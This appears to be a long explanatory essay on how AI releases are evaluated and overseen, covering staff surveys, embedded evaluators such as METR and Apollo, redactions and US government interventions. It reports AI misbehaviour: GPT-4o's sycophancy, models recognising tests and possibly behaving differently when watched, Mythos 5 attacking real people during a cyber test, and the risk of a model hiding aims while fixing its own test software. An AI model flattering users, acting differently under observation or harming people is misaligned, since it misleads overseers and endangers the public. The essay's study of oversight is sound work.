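Before the release, OpenAI had run its standard tests and tried the update on a small share of users. The test scores looked good, and users seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the testers had no score to support their concern. The company relied on the test scores and user data and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

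OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and people often like being agreed with. It then checked the model partly by whether users liked it, so the check was likely to approve the excessive agreement that the training had encouraged. This is an example of Goodhart's law.

The testers' unease was soft information, like an experienced loan officer's impression of a borrower. The testers also had a fair chance to develop skill, because they tried many versions of a model and could soon see how the public reacted to each. These are roughly the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition.

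One case can't show how reliable such testers are. People remember this warning because it proved right, and OpenAI hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose testers doubt 20 of every 100 updates, and 4 of those 20 would have gone wrong. Acting on every warning would delay 16 good updates to stop 4 bad ones. That might still be worthwhile if a delay lasts a week and a bad update reaches hundreds of millions of people.

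OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. Its Preparedness Framework wouldn't have stopped the update, because it covers severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not flattery.

### When staff replace the tests

Ten months later, Anthropic relied on staff opinion to support a release. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher if it scored below a certain level, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that level. The company therefore based its decision mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complicated work and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could do the job. In a note published that month, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out this ability required assessments "more subjective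 than we would like".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found serious problems with the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace such a researcher within three months. Staff who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as staff who put it close to zero. The survey's title and introduction also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

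Five of the 16 employees had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful about the model after reconsidering. One of the five never directly answered the question as intended. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

Contacting only those five made the result less reliable even if nobody felt pressured. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic had no reason to ask them. Rechecking only the unwelcome answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. The engineers in Gujarat avoided this problem by choosing at random which pollution readings to repeat.

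METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but it relied on later evidence rather than the survey. By the time of its review, people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model. The decision was probably right, but this doesn't show that the 16 employees were good judges. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, they were estimating something that had never happened, so they had no earlier cases to learn from.

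In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz also agreed with the release but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

The same difficulty arose with biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Two weeks before the model's release, Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold behind this judgment, saying that the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new threshold is better or just more convenient when a company rewrites it shortly before judging a model against it.

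By September, Anthropic held "with some uncertainty" that the next model, Mythos 5.1, was below the threshold. For Opus 5.5, released later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a more specific reason, which is that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the November decision on weapons but asked what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no team had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic hadn't said which score would be too high, so readers couldn't tell how close the model was to the limit.

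A precise number doesn't always settle the matter either. Anthropic's policy has a second threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if AI has plausibly doubled the speed of progress. If models normally become 9 times better in a year, by a measure combining computing power and efficiency, doubling the speed would make them 81 times better, because two years of growth would fit into one. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the threshold hadn't been crossed, while Mowshowitz thought the company should have treated it as crossed. The estimate is too close to 2, and its range too wide, to show who was right.

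### Models that suspect a test

Tests are also less informative when a model can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider trend that makes AI systems harder to oversee.

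Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, only 40 of 1,000 trials can reveal the problem, and the testers have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model never suspected a test, that chance would be less than one in 10,000.

The example assumes the worst. A model may behave the same way even when it registers that it might be in a test, but testers can't assume that it will. Anthropic's researchers have tried suppressing the patterns inside a model that seem to represent awareness of a test and then repeating their checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists, as one limitation of its safety argument, the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes.

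A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

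Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to be treating the situation as unreal. Good behaviour under the same conditions is harder to interpret. A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of ability, but a high score is still good evidence because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

### Days to test a model

Outside testers usually have days or weeks to examine a new model. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods that companies and testers have made public, and checked some of them by hand. The last row of the table comes from METR's account of its own work (METR, 2026).

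| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. Outside testers have had about as much time to test some of the world's most capable AI models as Fast Grants gave itself to decide on a research proposal.

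The comparison is a little unfair, because companies test their own models throughout training and many outside tests have no published dates. Testers can also start before a model is finished. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before the model's release.

Short testing periods still limit what testers can learn. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. AISI had three working days with the same model. In that time, testers can run existing tests, but they can hardly develop new ones for a model whose abilities exceed what those tests can measure. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper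 limit on the model's abilities. It would have needed to develop harder tasks to do so.

Company staff are also short of time. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. A model with harmful aims could have used that access to hide them. Anthropic thought the danger was small in this case but warned that staff under pressure might accept changes they didn't fully understand.

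### A limit set by one number

A single measurement that every company can calculate is appealing if thresholds are ambiguous and tests become less useful over time. On 30 November 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed using one. AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

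Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower perplexity is better. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a passage. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. The perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4, which is the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

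The measure is quick to calculate, and nobody has to decide what "severe" means. But four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that it is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. This can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

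A company could game a perplexity measurement by adding a step that spreads half of the model's probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Suppose the model gives every correct word a probability of 0.8, for a perplexity of 1.25. With the added step, the correct word would get a probability of about 0.4, and the perplexity would double to 2.5. The model would still rank the words in the same order, and the company could remove the step whenever it wanted to use the model's full ability.

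An inspector with access to the model would probably notice such a crude trick. The companies would also have to agree on which text to use, since some passages are much easier to predict than others, and on how to compare models that divide text into different units. Perplexity could therefore be a useful warning that a model has become much stronger, but only if someone independent checks how each company measured it. Kaplan did publish Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offer to work with others on better measures.

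### Auditors who report to the board

Most of the problems in these cases were in how a company handled evidence. Anthropic wrote a survey with a leading title, and OpenAI had no rule for what to do when testers disagreed with the scores. An internal audit department could look for such problems without having to decide whether a model is dangerous.

Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board, so the managers whose decisions they check aren't supposed to control them. Banks and publicly traded companies usually have them. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve AI companies, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

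*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that an internal audit department could check. It could examine the model itself, for example by testing whether the filters block dangerous answers. It could also examine the systems around the model, including who can copy it and whether anyone would notice a theft. The third is how the company makes decisions, including who can stop a release and whether warnings reach that person.

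Checking the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive, can delay a release, and produces results that go out of date quickly. Checking how the company makes decisions costs less and stays useful for longer, because committees change less often than models. Major AI models have been coming out about every 110 days, so auditing one model a year would miss most of them. A yearly audit of the decision process could cover about three releases.

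Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Employees can see secret information with less risk of a leak, and outsiders add expertise and some independence. The auditors would need to interview staff and read internal test results, because policies and organisation charts wouldn't show how people actually made a decision.

Internal auditors would still depend on the company for their pay, and a board that wants a quick release may not welcome bad news. The auditors could also end up checking only paperwork, as Michael Power warned about audits in general. Anthropic already reviews its own compliance and has promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but the outside review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had surveyed its staff before a release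 without assessing whether the survey was any good.

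## Can outside evaluators be close enough to know and independent enough to be believed?

Internal auditors see a company's secrets but depend on the company for their pay. Outsiders who test a model for a few days before its release are more independent but see much less. As a middle option, Anthropic and OpenAI began trying embedded evaluators in late 2026. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The company keeps a contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's public report, called a redaction right. Readers have to trust the evaluator about evidence they can't see, even though the evaluator may have friends at the company and needs its permission to come back.

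### What the companies agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he did so after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

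Anthropic started with METR, the nonprofit that had criticised its staff survey in May, and announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

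A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their terms differ a good deal. The table draws on the companies' announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

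| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Length and staff | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Ongoing, six staff | Its own reports, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Four months, six staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First of two planned assessments | Its own report, with redactions of confidential information |
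| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Continuing | Selected lessons, since its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems first. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but harder to justify for a finding about whether OpenAI should release a model, because it could last until after the release.

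Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. This is a serious restriction because outsiders can test released models without special access. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would learn about a problem that appears only in the internal model, but the public would not.

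Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish what its staff learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This applies, for example, if an engineer tells them that a test was badly designed. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

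Critics told NPR that these terms fall far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI must also approve in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

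Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen good organisations but hadn't kept Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. But an outside group whose findings go mainly to a company's own researchers isn't much of a check on that company.

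### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

When Anthropic announced the new access, METR had already spent two months inside the company studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps a company build better AI faster, the company has less time to understand each model before the next one arrives.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

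METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model succeeded. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

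The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

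The 1.9 figure includes faster progress from any cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation, but it thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

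METR also compared the published and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said it was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

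This mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. The comparison is good evidence that close access lets evaluators correct a misleading impression, even when every sentence behind it is defensible.

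### Evidence that only METR saw

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still state its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed what it couldn't describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in Anthropic's algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

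In Stein's terms, the redactions turned hard information into soft information. Inside Anthropic, anyone with permission could check the records, but once Anthropic removed them from the report, readers had to rely on METR's account of them. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on that judgment more than would be ideal.

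Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since competitors could use an estimate of how much a new training method helped to decide whether to copy it. But evidence that would help a competitor could also embarrass Anthropic, and readers can't tell which pieces would do so.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee covering business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

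Anthropic also narrowed the assessment partway through by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, and it disclosed the change. A company that controls an assessment's scope can avoid a question this way without redacting anything, while allowing honest reporting on everything else. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic dropped the check for that reason.

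Anthropic could reduce the need for trust without publishing its secrets. A second qualified group, which METR hadn't chosen, could read the redacted evidence and announce only whether it reached the same conclusion. This would work like the back-checks in Gujarat. The second group would need similar skills but a different social circle, or it might make the same mistakes as METR.

### What METR left out in May

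METR has been frank about how its relationships with companies affect its work. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how the company used them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

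However, any company could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. A company would have had the most reason to leave if its private report was bad, so readers of the public report can't assume the companies in it are typical of those that started. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admitted was subjective.

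METR explained that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, so it had offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions and recommended clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

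METR cut claims that were weak and beside the point, as any careful editor would, but it did so partly to protect its relationships. That gave it little reason to be as strict with weak claims that flattered a company. Even if each cut is defensible, the report as a whole may end up more favorable to the company than the evidence supports. METR deserves credit for admitting this motive, which helps readers decide how far to trust its silence on a subject. A confidential report after a financial crisis revealed similar deference at the New York Fed.

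### Friends, tokens and donors

The harshest critic of the arrangement is the newsletter writer SE Gyges, who answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) with a flat no a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. METR's disclosures support several of the article's factual claims, but others are weaker.

The claim about friendships is right. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client firm would normally have to withdraw from the audit. METR's disclosure doesn't establish whether any of its evaluators at Anthropic has a tie that close.

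METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, but its website says it uses "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and Gyges thinks the free ones are worth millions of dollars. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without free tokens. It couldn't buy access to Anthropic's private records at any price, so control over access gives Anthropic more leverage over METR than free tokens do.

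Gyges's argument about donors is more speculative. Gyges says METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would get it, but admits having no proof. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor RAND, though METR says there that it has many others.

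METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but that rule doesn't exclude investors in those companies. Its donors also include two funders from the AI safety network described earlier, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These ties mean that METR's donors, its staff and many of the people it assesses belong to one community, and a shared belief about which dangers matter could influence all of them. The ties don't give Anthropic direct control over METR's income.

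People in this community also move between organizations. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been discussing a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The precaution was sensible, since US patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. A cooling-off period, which bars evaluators from taking a job with a company for a set time after assessing it, would address the temptation more directly. OpenAI's protocols for its own assessors include one.

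Gyges also doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's roughly 35 employees evaluate models. That seems too harsh, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff, although some of them do other research. But Gyges's broader point is still right, because two and a half people can examine only a small part of what a company with thousands of employees does.

Gyges's strongest argument is about power. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel an examiner who annoys it, because the law gives the examiner a right to be there. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

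### Could anyone else do the job?

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that few organisations know how to assess the most advanced models. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it is in training. METR has tested models since 2023, including GPT-4 before its release. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models that anyone can download. Outsiders can do some of this work without a company's permission, but not on the unreleased models that matter most here.

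Not every part of the job requires expertise in AI, though. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. Accountants couldn't judge an estimate of research speed, but they could establish who had lived with whom, who had applied for which jobs, and where the money came from.

Access this deep also requires companies to trust evaluators to keep secrets. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A company would be reckless to show its training methods to strangers without such precautions, but it could build trust through security checks and contracts rather than friendship. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, although this gives OpenAI some influence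 over who assesses it.

METR's published criticism is the best evidence that it hasn't been captured. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's staff survey, in part because the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It published both its original review and a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to prefer the original. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet, so at least one company tolerated the criticism.

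A friendly evaluator's criticism is also more informative than its reassurance. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has crossed a danger threshold. A neutral evaluator would report 80% of crossings and raise a false alarm in 10% of cases without a crossing. A friendly evaluator would report only 50% of crossings but raise a false alarm in 2% of cases without one.

| Evaluator | Chance of a crossing after an all-clear | Chance after a warning |
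|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 67% |
| Friendly | 11% | 86% |

An all-clear from a friendly evaluator leaves about twice as much doubt as one from a less friendly evaluator. A warning from the friendly evaluator should worry the reader more, because that evaluator would be reluctant to give one.

METR's finding about the threshold may not count as bad news from a friend, because fast progress is not simply bad news for Anthropic. It may impress investors, and it supports Amodei's argument that the whole industry should slow down. METR's staff may also be more worried about AI than most people, which would make them readier to give such warnings. Readers would need to know which way METR leans to treat the finding as bad news from a friend, and they can't be certain.

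### Putting independence in writing

Some evaluators have begun to write down what independence requires. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, requirement 2.3 of the standard is that evaluators publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, so readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

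Transluce's policy shows which of Gyges's objections a written rule can address. Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control, and it owns no shares in AI developers. It may accept payment from developers for evaluations but must disclose it, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. Staff must report potential conflicts. At a minimum, nobody may evaluate a developer they work for, or one in which they, their spouse or a dependant has a significant financial interest.

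The minimum rule is strict about money but sets no definite limit on friendship. An evaluator whose closest friend designed OpenAI's tests would presumably have to report the friendship, and Transluce would then decide whether to take the evaluator off the project, have someone check the work, or do something else. A stricter rule on friendship would be hard to write, because excluding everyone with a friend at a leading AI company might leave very few qualified evaluators. But a rule about former partners and housemates would be workable and would cover the cases that Gyges finds most troubling.

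The policy also commits Transluce to publishing how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, unconditional donations from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

| Possible conflict | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Has never accepted any | Permitted with disclosure; none in 2025 |
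| Donations from their employees | Refused | 38% of revenue in 2025 |
| Free tokens or computing power | Accepted | Permitted with disclosure |

The figures are more useful than a general promise of independence because a reader can work out how the money might bias Transluce. Anthropic's employees gave it more than five times as much as OpenAI's did. If they own Anthropic shares, a damaging report about OpenAI could benefit them. When Transluce evaluates OpenAI, undue harshness is therefore as much a concern as leniency. Transluce seems to have anticipated this, since its policy also requires it to disclose money from a developer's immediate competitors. Disclosure doesn't remove the financial pressure, though, because an evaluator that lost more than a third of its income would probably have to cut staff.

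Readers can learn little from conflict-of-interest rules about how much an evaluator managed to see. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for that, with four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, so they can say whether a company's claims fit the evidence it showed them. At higher levels, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, so an all-clear would also mean that the company probably wasn't hiding anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

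Transluce's pilot appears to belong near the bottom of this scale, because it lasts six weeks and OpenAI decides what Transluce sees. METR's work at Anthropic is harder to judge. Its staff are there continuously, but Anthropic was able to drop a line of inquiry from the earlier assessment, which would rule out the top level. A label showing the level on the front of every report would help readers who don't have time to study the contract. Without one, "embedded" can describe both six weeks with a few models and an open-ended stay with access to most internal tools.

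### What employees can safely tell an evaluator

Evaluators often learn what to look for from casual conversations with staff. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI made such conversations look risky.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part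 of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. A company is entitled to punish staff who mishandle its secrets, even if they meant well. But whichever account is true, an employee who reads both has reason to be careful with evaluators, particularly if the line between helpful background and a policy breach is unclear.

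The terms OpenAI announced five weeks later make the line clearer. Approved employees know that the company permits them to talk to Apollo Research. But if an embarrassing finding appears, managers have a short list of people who might have suggested it. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

An evaluator could protect employees better by picking interviewees at random from a complete staff list. If it interviews 30 of 300 researchers, a manager can't tell from the schedule who has a complaint. But a researcher with an urgent warning would have only a one-in-ten chance of being interviewed, so staff would also need a way to contact the evaluator without their managers finding out.

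## What happens when governments rule on AI releases case by case?

A government can stop a release, whereas an embedded evaluator can only criticise it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and got OpenAI to hold back its next one. The government had not yet finished writing any rules for such decisions. It acted quickly, but outsiders couldn't see what standard it applied. The European Union and California have written laws, but neither requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. The EU can order a model off the market after release, while California can only fine the company.

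### Five weeks in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order on testing such models and invited technology executives to watch President Trump sign it. It cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. According to Lawfare, a legal website, the version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

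The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers would let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, chosen jointly by the developer and the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under its terms, the order cannot be used to create mandatory licensing.

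A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few trusted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

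Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

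Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new filter against the weakness that worried the government. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested it. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

| Decision | Public criteria | Public evidence | How a company could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | A classified threshold, set by the NSA's director | None | The order creates no enforceable rights |
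| Directive of 12 June | None | None from the government | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue |
| Limit on GPT-5.6, 26 June | None | OpenAI's own test results | Refuse the request |
| Lifting of controls, 30 June | Promises by Anthropic, but no general standard | Anthropic's account of the tests | Not applicable |

### A warning from a trusted partner

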